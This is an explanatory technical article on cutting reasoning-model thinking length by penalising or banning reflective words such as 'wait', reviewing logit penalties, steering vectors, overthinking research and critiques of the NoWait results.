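# Shortening a reasoning model's thinking by suppressing reflective words such as "wait"

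## Reasoning models, reflective words and the two places to intervene

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought, called the thinking phase, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made this type of model well known in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, followed in early 2025, and its openly published weights let outside researchers study the internals of a reasoning model. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of R1-style models, describes the thinking phase as a series of steps, usually separated by blank lines. Some steps contain words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a return to earlier work.

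Here is an invented example. The question is how much change a customer gets from a 50-euro note after buying 12 pens at 3 euros each, and the thinking phase runs:

> The customer buys 12 pens at 3 euros each, so the pens cost 12 × 3 = 36 euros. The change is 50 − 36 = 14 euros. Wait, let me double-check. Ten pens cost 30 euros and two more cost 6, which makes 36. Taking 36 from 50 leaves 14. Yes, 14 euros. The answer is 14 euros.

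The answer appears by the end of the second paragraph, and the third, the longest of the four, derives the same number again. That third paragraph is a reflection step, a stretch of thinking that re-examines earlier work, and "wait" is the reflective word that opens it. The word and the step usually occur together, but not always. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, found re-checks that open with "Hold on, is that right?" and others with no marker. They also print a trace in which a model works out how many duck eggs a woman has left to sell. The first "Wait" in that trace opens a calculation the model has not done yet, rather than a re-check.

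These methods act on the model while it runs to try to stop it from writing that third paragraph. They differ from asking for brevity in the prompt, cutting the thinking off at a fixed number of tokens, and retraining the model to think less.

An earlier method, budget forcing, became known for lengthening the thinking, although it can also end it early. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *s1* in January 2025. Whenever their 32-billion-parameter model was about to stop thinking, they blocked the marker that ends the thinking phase and appended "Wait". Accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems, and then flattened out. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending the word sometimes helps, sometimes hurts, and for most problems barely changes the answer.

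If adding an extra "wait" often helps little, suppressing one may do little harm. This inference is suggestive at best, because budget forcing inserts the word where the model was about to stop, while a "wait" that the model writes unprompted may come where there is something to fix.

### What the thinking costs

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so longer thinking delays the answer and increases the bill. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the thinking for one response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are charged as output although the customer never sees them. The thinking also takes up room in the model's context window. A response can hit its length limit before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays. OpenAI's customers can turn down a reasoning effort setting, but the methods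 described here are mostly for people who run a model themselves and can change what happens inside it.

To measure how much of a model's thinking is reflection, Yan and colleagues split each reasoning trace into steps at its blank lines and counted a step as reflective if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". Reflective steps made up 23.2% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 35.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their introduction gives these figures as a range of 23–36%, but both come from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A distilled model is trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. For two other distilled models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the shares on GSM8K were 33.0% and 40.4%.

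These figures are rough. When Yan and colleagues had a larger model mark where each reflection began, their keywords caught only 59% of those places, and about a third of the steps the keywords flagged did not begin a reflection. The figures are still a useful yardstick. A method that deleted every flagged step and nothing else would save roughly a quarter to two fifths of the thinking. A method that saves much more has also removed either reflection that the keywords missed or ordinary reasoning.

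### How a model produces one token

At every token position, the model holds a vector called an activation, often made up of several thousand numbers. The activation passes through the model's layers in turn. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes the result. Each of these two components adds its output to the vector that came in, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

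After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the latest position into logits: one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v,

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the whole process starts again with the longer text as input. This loop is why a single word can matter so much. Once "Wait" is on the page, every later token depends on it, and the likeliest continuation is a re-check.

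There are two places on this path where one can step in. The later one is at the logits, just before the softmax. Choose a list of reflective words and subtract a fixed amount α from the logit of each:

z′(v) = z(v) − α for every token v on the list.

All other logits stay unchanged. This is a logit penalty, and a ban is a logit penalty with α so large that the token never appears. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the formula in this general form.

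Suppose that only three tokens can follow the second paragraph of the pen example: "Wait" with a logit of 5, "The" with 4 and "So" with 3. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A penalty of 3 on "Wait" lowers its logit to 2 and changes the probabilities to 9%, 67% and 24%, so the most likely next paragraph is now the one that begins "The answer is". Subtracting α from a listed word's logit divides its odds against any unlisted word by exp(α), about 20 when α is 3, and leaves the odds among unlisted words unchanged. A mild penalty therefore mostly removes listed words that were only slightly ahead. If the logit of "Wait" were 10 above the next highest instead of 1, a penalty of 3 would leave it 7 above, and "Wait" would still be almost certain.

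The other place is earlier, in the activations. Take a vector d that points in the direction associated with reflection and add a multiple of it to the activation h at one or more layers:

h′ = h + λd.

A negative λ pushes the activation away from reflection, and a positive λ pushes it towards reflection. The vector d is a steering vector, which researchers usually obtain by comparing average activations from two groups of examples. The approach assumes that a behaviour as loosely defined as "re-checking one's work" corresponds to a direction. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey the research on this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* and conclude that reasoning behaviours appear as directions that one can steer along.

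Steering's effect on the next word is harder to predict than a penalty's, and no simple factor like exp(α) describes it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the remaining layers still have to process the shifted activation, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts. But steering needs no list of words while it runs. If d captures what re-checks have in common, subtracting it should make both "wait" and "hold on, is that right?" less likely, whereas a penalty on "wait" still lets the model start the same re-check in other words.

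### Strength and window

Both interventions have a strength and a window, and most of the practical work lies in setting them.

The strength of the intervention is written α for a penalty and λ for a steering vector. Values of α can at least be compared across papers in terms of odds, but values of λ cannot, because λ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and how the researchers computed it. A λ of −0.5 may therefore have a weak effect in one paper and a strong effect in another.

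The window is the set of token positions at which the intervention is active. Wang and colleagues apply their penalty to the first β tokens of each "thought", a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach. Setting either α or β to zero gives back the unmodified model. Steering can apply to every token the model generates or only to selected ones. Yan and colleagues, for instance, steer only at the first token after each blank line.

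A wide window is riskier for steering than for a penalty on a few well-chosen words. "Wait" has almost no chance of coming next in the middle of a sentence, so penalizing it there changes almost nothing. A steering vector changes every activation it is added to, whether or not the model was about to re-check its work. The penalty's advantage shrinks as the list of words grows. Besides "wait" and "hmm", the common targets listed in the survey by Yue and colleagues include "but", "now", "other" and "any", which appear in many sentences where the model isn't re-checking anything.

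### Overthinking and underthinking

The argument for suppressing reflective words is that much of a reasoning model's thinking is wasted. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) named this waste overthinking in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Their main example is QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which answered "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" with 13 solutions in a row. It had the right answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total. In more than 92% of the QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

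In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's thinking comes after its accuracy peaks. They took thinking traces from six open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from every cut. For each trace, they then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the full trace was 9.03 percentage points lower than at the peak.

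The 9 points are a ceiling that no real method is likely to reach, because finding the peak requires knowing the right answer, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. The difference between benchmarks is more informative. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak and lowered accuracy by only 1.83 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points. Some of that drop may be luck, since the questions are multiple choice and an undecided model can pass through the right option on its way to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which a model drifts from a correct early answer to a wrong final one. Cutting either kind saves money, and cutting the harmful kind could also raise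 accuracy.

Underthinking is the opposite failure, in which the model abandons a promising line of thought, or stops, before working it through. Wang and colleagues coined the term and designed their logit penalty to reduce underthinking rather than to shorten responses as such. In their tests, reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones and switched approach far more often. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that could have led to the right answer, according to two distilled models that were right about 82% of the time when checked against known cases. In one response of 7,681 tokens, QwQ found a workable approach within the first 411, dropped it, tried some two dozen others and ended with a guess.

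But dropping an approach is often right. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish premature switches, where the model leaves a line that could still succeed, from justified ones, where it leaves a line it has already ruled out. They rebuilt Qwen3-8B's traces on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks as trees of intermediate results, and computed whether each branch could still lead to a solution. When the model abandoned a branch that could, it typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before coming back, yet such traces were barely more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length. In these tasks, underthinking mostly wasted tokens. The detection is unreliable, since human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the system flagged as underthinking. Flagging by words such as "alternatively" did slightly worse, at 27%.

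Half of the steps flagged by reflective words left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution, so penalising those words would block justified switches about as often as premature ones.

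## What "wait" does, and which reflection is redundant

Before suppressing "wait" in a model, it makes sense to check whether the model uses the word and whether removing it would make the answers worse. Some strong reasoning models rarely write it. In others, it sometimes starts a pointless re-check and sometimes comes just before the model finds a mistake.

### Where the word comes from

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to practice problems. Reflective words became several times more frequent during training, which encouraged the view that models discover "wait" for themselves because re-checking helps them reach correct answers. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues tested this view. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 model endpoints (released or final versions of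 models), counted "wait" in all its spellings, and compared the counts with each model's documented training.

In 18 of these cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one fresh from pretraining, that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote the word 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. The single exception, a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base, reached 0.29 per 1,000. (The accuracy gains are somewhat flattering, because a base model can score badly just from an unfamiliar prompt format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base got 10.8% with one prompt and 35.8% with another.)

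Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the training that produces distilled models, had the opposite effect. It added "wait" to the output of 13 of the 14 models whose base lacked it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, has the same base as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and scores about the same, 89.5%, but writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published every training stage, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data included thinking traces.

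Most of this evidence is observational, since the models differ in many other ways, but Kou and colleagues also ran an experiment. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 512 traces whose sentences open with "Wait,", after which it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They then applied their own reinforcement learning recipe. After 400 steps, the model didn't use the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the word. OLMo-3's published recipe started from a base that already used it and raised the rate from 5.07 to 12.68 per 1,000 tokens.

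A model can be good at competition mathematics without ever writing "wait", as Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned to solve problems without the word, shows. Suppressing the word could still hurt Qwen3-8B, which learned to solve problems with it, because a ban pushes the model into text unlike what it produced in training.

What does follow is that usage depends on a model's training data and has to be measured. These are some of the rates that Kou and colleagues report:

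| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.4 to 0.8, depending on reasoning effort |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 0.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | below 0.01 |

At these rates, a 5,000-token trace contains about 20 instances of "wait" from Qwen3-8B and four or five from the much newer Qwen3.8-27B. The count covers only the word, so it doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B reflects less.

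Counting a single reflective word can be misleading. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, rarely writes "wait", but it opens sentences with "but" at a reported rate of 98.3 per 1,000 and with "perhaps" at 28.1. If the rate is per 1,000 tokens, nearly one token in ten would be "but". That is unlikely in readable text, so the unit may be different or the output may contain loops. Either way, a penalty on "wait" would barely affect this model.

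### "Wait" as an error alarm

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to write "wait" after a mistake, using a method that needs no human or model to judge the reasoning. For each problem, they prepared the opening steps of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error inserted. In the pen example from the previous section, one version would have 12 × 3 = 36 and the other 12 × 3 = 34. They then had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate is how often it appears after the error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appears after the clean version.

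In the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model, the one whose rate had risen to 12.68, "wait" followed 73.7% of the prefixes with an error and 25.4% of the clean ones. For the base model before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the word is no more likely after an error than after a correct step. Here it rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Kou and colleagues had predicted in advance that heavy use would wear out the link between the word and errors, and they were wrong.

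A ban on "wait" therefore removes an error signal as well as false alarms. How much of each it removes depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If an error has just occurred at 50 of 1,000 points in a model's reasoning, then at the rates above, "wait" would follow about 37 of the 50 errors and about 241 of the 950 correct steps. Only 13% of these instances would follow an error, so a ban would remove mostly useless instances, but also all 37 useful ones. On harder problems, with errors at 200 of the 1,000 points, the useful share would be 42%.

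OLMo-3 RL-Zero is a research model, and most people run models that developers have fine-tuned before any reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues also report sensitivity for OLMo-3 models of that kind, taking all revision words together. It is 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and 0.86 at 32 billion, compared with 1.09 for RL-Zero on the same measure. The signal seems to be about as good in the fine-tuned models.

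The test may overstate the harm a ban would do, for two reasons. First, it records whether the model wrote the word, not whether it then fixed the error. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through reasoning traces, found that self-reflection corrects very few of them. Second, a model may check its work even without the word. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) found that two distilled models kept verifying their work after losing such words. The errors in the test were also all planted arithmetic slips. A model may be worse at noticing its own mistakes, in which case the true hit rate is lower.

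Kou and colleagues tried to keep the uses of "wait" that flag a real problem and remove the rest, by blocking the word only after steps where the model had been nearly certain of each next token. They tested this on four models, and it did not meet the criteria they had set beforehand.

### Before and after the answer

Another way to separate useful from useless instances is by their place in the trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points, asked the model for its answer at each cut, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct one. This probability often rose sharply at one point, which they call the probability jump, rather than climbing gradually as they had expected. They located the jump by comparing the average probability over the four steps before each position with the average over the four steps after, and choosing the position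 with the largest difference.

A "wait" before the jump, while the model is still looking for the answer, counts as rethinking. Typical continuations are "Wait, but in this case" and "Wait, but actually". A "wait" after the jump, when the model has effectively found the answer, counts as re-checking (their term is recall), as in "Wait, but let me double-check". In the pen example, the jump comes by the end of the second paragraph, so its "wait" is a re-check.

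Hwang and colleagues found that many rethinking "waits" cluster close to the jump, but this is weak evidence that they help, because the study defined rethinking as whatever comes before the jump. Their comparison of two models with the same base is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B from about 1,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1. The s1.1 model wrote about one and a half times as many rethinking "waits", but those in the R1 model were about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer. Apparently a thousand examples can teach a model to write "wait" without teaching it when to do so. Hwang and colleagues describe all these findings as correlational.

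They also blocked the five words most associated with wrong answers. Averaged over mathematics and science questions, the R1 model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1's rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. This fits the idea that "wait" helps the R1 model more than it helps s1.1, but the lists of blocked words also contained "in" and "if", so the drop can't be attributed to reflective words alone.

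The evidence that later re-checks are redundant is much stronger. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to mark every line of a trace that states a candidate answer, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of these reflections ended on the same answer as before, right or wrong. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

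That small gain is compatible with the 9-point loss that Guan and colleagues measured between a trace's best moment and its end, because they chose the best cut with hindsight, whereas Kang and colleagues took the first answer the model wrote. A method that has to work without an answer key can't choose the best cut, so stopping all re-checks will probably lower accuracy by one or several points. Whether using a sixth to a half fewer tokens is worth that loss depends on the application.

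Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems than on hard ones, as Chen and colleagues had with QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also reports that the answer a model would give if interrupted often stops changing while much of the reasoning is still to come.

But their definition of reflection excludes any rethinking before the first answer, so the 90% figure doesn't justify banning reflective words from the whole trace.

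Evidence from inside larger models also suggests that reflection is more than show. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the probe for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident at every step in 215 of 522 traces. Reconsiderations, backtracks and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. The model was thus about twice as likely to change course when its activations showed real uncertainty. The difference is solid, but smaller than the phrase "almost exclusively" in the paper's abstract implies.

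A model's uncertainty over a whole trace is a fair guide to whether its reflection is redundant, but a poor guide to whether any one "wait" is. Boppana and colleagues checked whether a visible change of course comes within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction. With DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as frequent after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, the words seemed to come before the shift, and changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially.

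### How likely is "wait"?

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more sweeping case against "wait". They counted what they call thinking tokens, such as "wait", "hmm", "however", "but" and "okay", in 6,023 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The average response contained 106 thinking tokens, 37% of which were "wait". Incorrect responses contained twice as many thinking tokens as correct ones.

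The association doesn't show that the words cause the errors, because hard problems produce both more wrong answers and more reflection. Hwang and colleagues found the same association in a larger model from the same family. At the start of a paragraph, "wait" had an average probability of 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in traces that ended in a right one. They interpret this as a sign that the model uses the word to try to repair a failing line of thought. Neither study controlled for problem difficulty, so the words may contribute to errors or may be attempts to fix them.

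Ding and colleagues also report that the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred, and they call the model systematically overconfident in the word. But they averaged only over places where the model had written "wait", which raises the average because a model mostly writes a word where the word is likely. If p(i) is the probability of "wait" at position i, the average over all N positions is Σp(i)/N. The average over places where sampling produced the word is, in expectation, Σp(i)²/Σp(i), which gives high-probability positions far more weight.

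For example, suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.9 at 10 out of 1,000 positions, 0.1 at 90 others, and zero at the rest. The model will write the word about 18 times, half of them at the 10 likely positions and half at the 90 unlikely ones. Its probability averages 0.5 at the positions where the model writes it and 0.018 over all positions.

Ding and colleagues made the bias worse by using only the 100 responses with the most "waits", where the model may have been stuck in a loop. Their counts are also hard to reconcile. If the average response has 106 thinking tokens and 37% of them are "wait", it contains about 39 "waits", so the top 100 should contain at least 3,900, but they report 492.

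Hwang and colleagues averaged the probability of "wait" over positions whether or not the word appeared there. In correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was 15.4% after a paragraph break, 2.15% after a full stop and 0.03% over all positions. The last figure looks too low, because a word's average probability should roughly match how often it appears. Kou and colleagues counted a frequency of about 0.3% for this model, which is still far below 0.88.

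The 0.88 is useful for a narrower purpose, estimating how large a penalty is needed to remove the "waits" that a model writes. A penalty of 3 divides the odds of "wait" by about 20, which lowers a probability of 0.154 to less than 0.01 but a probability of 0.88 only to about 0.27.

When Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of further "waits" over the next 20 positions rose a hundredfold. This suggests that one "wait" makes others more likely, so preventing the first might prevent several. But if the probability was very small to begin with, it could still be small after the increase.

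### Deciding for a particular model

The first measurement to make before choosing an intervention is how often the model writes reflective words. The count should use a few hundred traces generated on the kind of problem the model will face, with the sampling settings it will run under, because both matter a great deal. In the data from Kou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote "wait" 3.37 times per 1,000 tokens on grade-school problems and 6.04 times on the 2025 AIME. It is better to count words in the finished text than to look for one token, since the same word can correspond to several tokens. The count should also include "but", "alternatively", "hmm" and any other words that open a re-check in a sample of traces read by eye. Responses that hit the length limit should be counted separately, as they are often loops. Qwen3.5-4B's rate is 3.82 over all responses but 1.68 over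 those that finished.

If the words are rare, suppressing them is pointless, and a steering vector or another method is more likely to shorten the output.

If they are common, the next step is to check whether they come before or after the first correct answer, which requires problems with known answers. The method of Kang and colleagues needs the least compute. A second model marks each line that states a candidate answer, and the candidates are then compared with the key. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it marked in 100 traces. Hwang and colleagues cut the trace and forced an answer, which also catches cases where the model could give the answer before writing it down but needs many more runs.

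Asking another model directly whether each "wait" led to a real correction is riskier. Kou and colleagues tried something similar on OLMo-3 RL-Zero. One judge model's labels showed the share of sentences that revise earlier work falling from 26.0% to 12.9% over training, while human labels on the same sentences showed it rising from 1.3% to 15.9%.

The reflective words then fall into three groups: those before the first correct answer, those after it, and those in traces that never reach one. If most come after, suppressing them can shorten the thinking a lot with little loss of accuracy, especially if suppression can start only after the model has stated an answer. In live use nobody knows whether that answer is correct, so the share of first answers that are wrong but later corrected gives an estimate of the accuracy lost. This share is worth measuring separately for easy and hard problems.

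If most uses of "wait" come before the first correct answer, a ban mainly suppresses rethinking, and the injected-error test can show how much error detection the ban would remove. If the hit rate is close to the false-alarm rate, the word carries little information in that model and can probably be removed. With rates like OLMo-3's, a mild penalty is a safer start than a ban.

Traces that never reach a correct answer are the hardest to interpret. The "waits" in them may be failed attempts to correct the reasoning, or they may have kept the model from finishing. The only way to find out is to suppress the words on those problems and see whether any answers change.

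## Banning reflective words outright

The simplest way to suppress reflective words is to ban them. In June 2025, Wang, Feng and colleagues (a different team from the Wang, Liu and colleagues who introduced the logit penalty) proposed the best-known method of this kind, NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They claim that a ban shortens the thinking considerably and leaves accuracy about the same. This holds up fairly well on easy mathematics but poorly on hard mathematics. They also argue that how much accuracy a model loses depends on how it was trained, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first looks.

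### From frequent words to banned tokens

Wang, Feng and colleagues took their word list from a single model, QwQ-32B. They ran it 32 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and picked out the most frequent words. They describe the list as the 15 most frequent words, but it contains 17. Four are interjections ("wait", "hmm", "oh" and "ah"), three are about checking ("check", "verify" and "double-check"), five introduce a different option ("other", "another", "maybe", "alternative" and "alternatively"), and five are everyday words ("any", "now", "again", "but" and "however"). They must also have judged which words signal reflection, because the most common words in any English text are ones like "the".

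For each model they want to shorten, they then search the vocabulary for every token whose text contains one of the 17 words. This catches "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and the version with a leading space, which are all separate tokens. They remove unreasonable matches by hand. During generation, they set the logits of the matches that remain to a large negative value at every position in the response.

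In the pen example, "Wait" had a probability of 67%, "The" 24% and "So" 9%. A ban on "Wait" leaves "The" with 73% and "So" with 27%, since the odds between them stay the same. This is harmless when a good alternative was close behind. But if the model was 99% sure that the next word was "another", a ban makes every other token 100 times as likely, and a token with a probability of 0.5% becomes an even bet. (A moderate penalty would leave "another" in place.)

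Wang, Feng and colleagues print a trace in which this seems to have happened. QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons about images and video, describes a physics demonstration in English, but the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other" appear mid-sentence. All three English words are on the list, and the model wasn't about to re-check anything in any of these places.

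Substring matching also catches words that merely contain a listed word, such as "know" (which contains "now"), "many" ("any"), "against" ("again"), "mother" ("other") and "distribution" ("but"), which is hard to avoid in a probability problem. Common words like these are usually single tokens, so without the manual filter a model could write them only by assembling them from smaller pieces. Wang, Feng and colleagues give one example of a match they removed, "Ohio", which contains "oh". The vocabularies of current open models often have 150,000 tokens or more, and short entries such as "oh", "ah" and "any" probably match hundreds of them. Two people filtering these matches by hand are likely to end up with different bans.

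A safer rule is to strip spaces and punctuation from each token, convert it to lower case, and ban the token only if the result exactly matches a listed word. This bans all four versions of "wait" but not "know". With either rule, the final list of banned tokens is worth reading before running anything.

### Results on larger models

Wang, Feng and colleagues report five runs per benchmark, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If a response reached the limit before the thinking ended, they counted it as wrong and entered its length as 32,768. These are their results on competition mathematics for three models that had been through reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without and with the ban, then the change in length:

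| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 66.67% to 68.00%, which is two more correct answers in 150 attempts (five runs on 30 problems), too few to distinguish from noise. Accuracy on these problems probably did not change much. Some of the gains may also come from how unfinished responses were scored. A response stuck in a loop counts as wrong and as maximum length, so a ban that breaks a few loops raises accuracy and lowers average length without improving the reasoning.

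The list of banned words came from QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025, which is also one of the tests. This overlap probably matters little, because the words were chosen by frequency, without using the correct answers, and the ban shortened the model's thinking almost as much on AMC 2023, an easier competition, as on AIME 2025.

The reduction in reasoning length varies a lot between models. Qwen3-32B's reasoning became only 13–16% shorter on mathematics, well below the 27–51% that the paper's abstract reports for the best cases. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, its reasoning became 15% shorter and its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 63.1%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the method doesn't compromise the model's usefulness.

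Still, the ban reduces accuracy much less than removing the thinking altogether. Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B with its thinking phase already filled in and closed, containing only a sentence that said the thinking was finished. Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 40.0%, and the model still wrote about 8,200 tokens per problem. On the older QwQ-32B-Preview, they compared NoWait with O1-Pruner, a method that retrains the model to write less. On AIME 2024, the retrained model used fewer tokens than NoWait (4,289 against 5,764) but scored 33.3%, while NoWait kept the original accuracy of 42.0%.

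Models that reason about images had the largest token savings and some of the largest accuracy losses. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens on EMMA-mini, a set of science, mathematics and coding questions with pictures, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 34.75% to 27.50%. On three other image benchmarks, it used 40–51% fewer tokens and lost 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. QvQ-72B-Preview also lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 4.0 points.

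The 60% cut suggests that the ban removed ordinary reasoning from Kimi-VL as well as re-checks, since Yan and colleagues counted a much smaller share of their models' thinking as reflection. The comparison is loose because they studied text models working on mathematics.

The QvQ trace with the foreign words is an example. The question is how a pendulum's energy changes when a woman adds a new item to the experiment, ignoring friction. Without the ban, the model takes 2,119 tokens, switches between several options and settles on "keep same" because energy is conserved. With the ban, it takes 445 tokens, describes the video from beginning to end, and then gives the same correct option without any argument for it. Wang, Feng and colleagues present the second trace as more straightforward, but it is shorter because it leaves out the physics.

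### Distilled models and an outside rerun

Wang, Feng and colleagues found that the ban clearly hurt three smaller Qwen3 models on harder problems. The models have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers describe them as distilled. The models did about as well with the ban as without it on AMC 2023. The researchers report losses of more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, but their full results show losses of 4.7 to 5.3 points on the first and 13.3 to 16.7 on the second.

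Their explanation is that a distilled model has learned the form of a long chain of thought by imitation, including its reflective words, and reasons poorly without them, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning depends less on the form. This is plausible, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

Within the Qwen3 family, the one model they count as trained by reinforcement learning is also the largest, so size could explain the difference just as well. The distinction between types of training is also blurred. Kou and colleagues list QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus among the models that learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, and classify Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as having had both kinds of training.

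The unmodified scores on AIME 2025 are also odd. The 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 70.0%, 74.6% and 78.0%, all above the 66.7% of the 32-billion-parameter model. If the smaller models' baselines were too high by luck, part of their drop is only a return to normal. (Another entry is almost certainly an error. It has Qwen3-4B rising from 53.5% to 76.3% on GPQA-Diamond under the ban, above every other Qwen3 score in the table.)

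An independent rerun helps here. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, tested a ban on six models, as a point of comparison for a method of their own that ends the thinking early. Four of their models also appear in the original tests:

| Model | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, rerun | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 83.3 | 75.8 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 68.3 → 56.7 |
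| Qwen3-14B | 78.7 → 73.3 | 71.7 → 70.0 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 69.2 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 → 65.3 | 68.8 → 56.7 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 59.6 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.7 → 26.7 | 49.5 → 40.0 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 37.6 → 26.7 |

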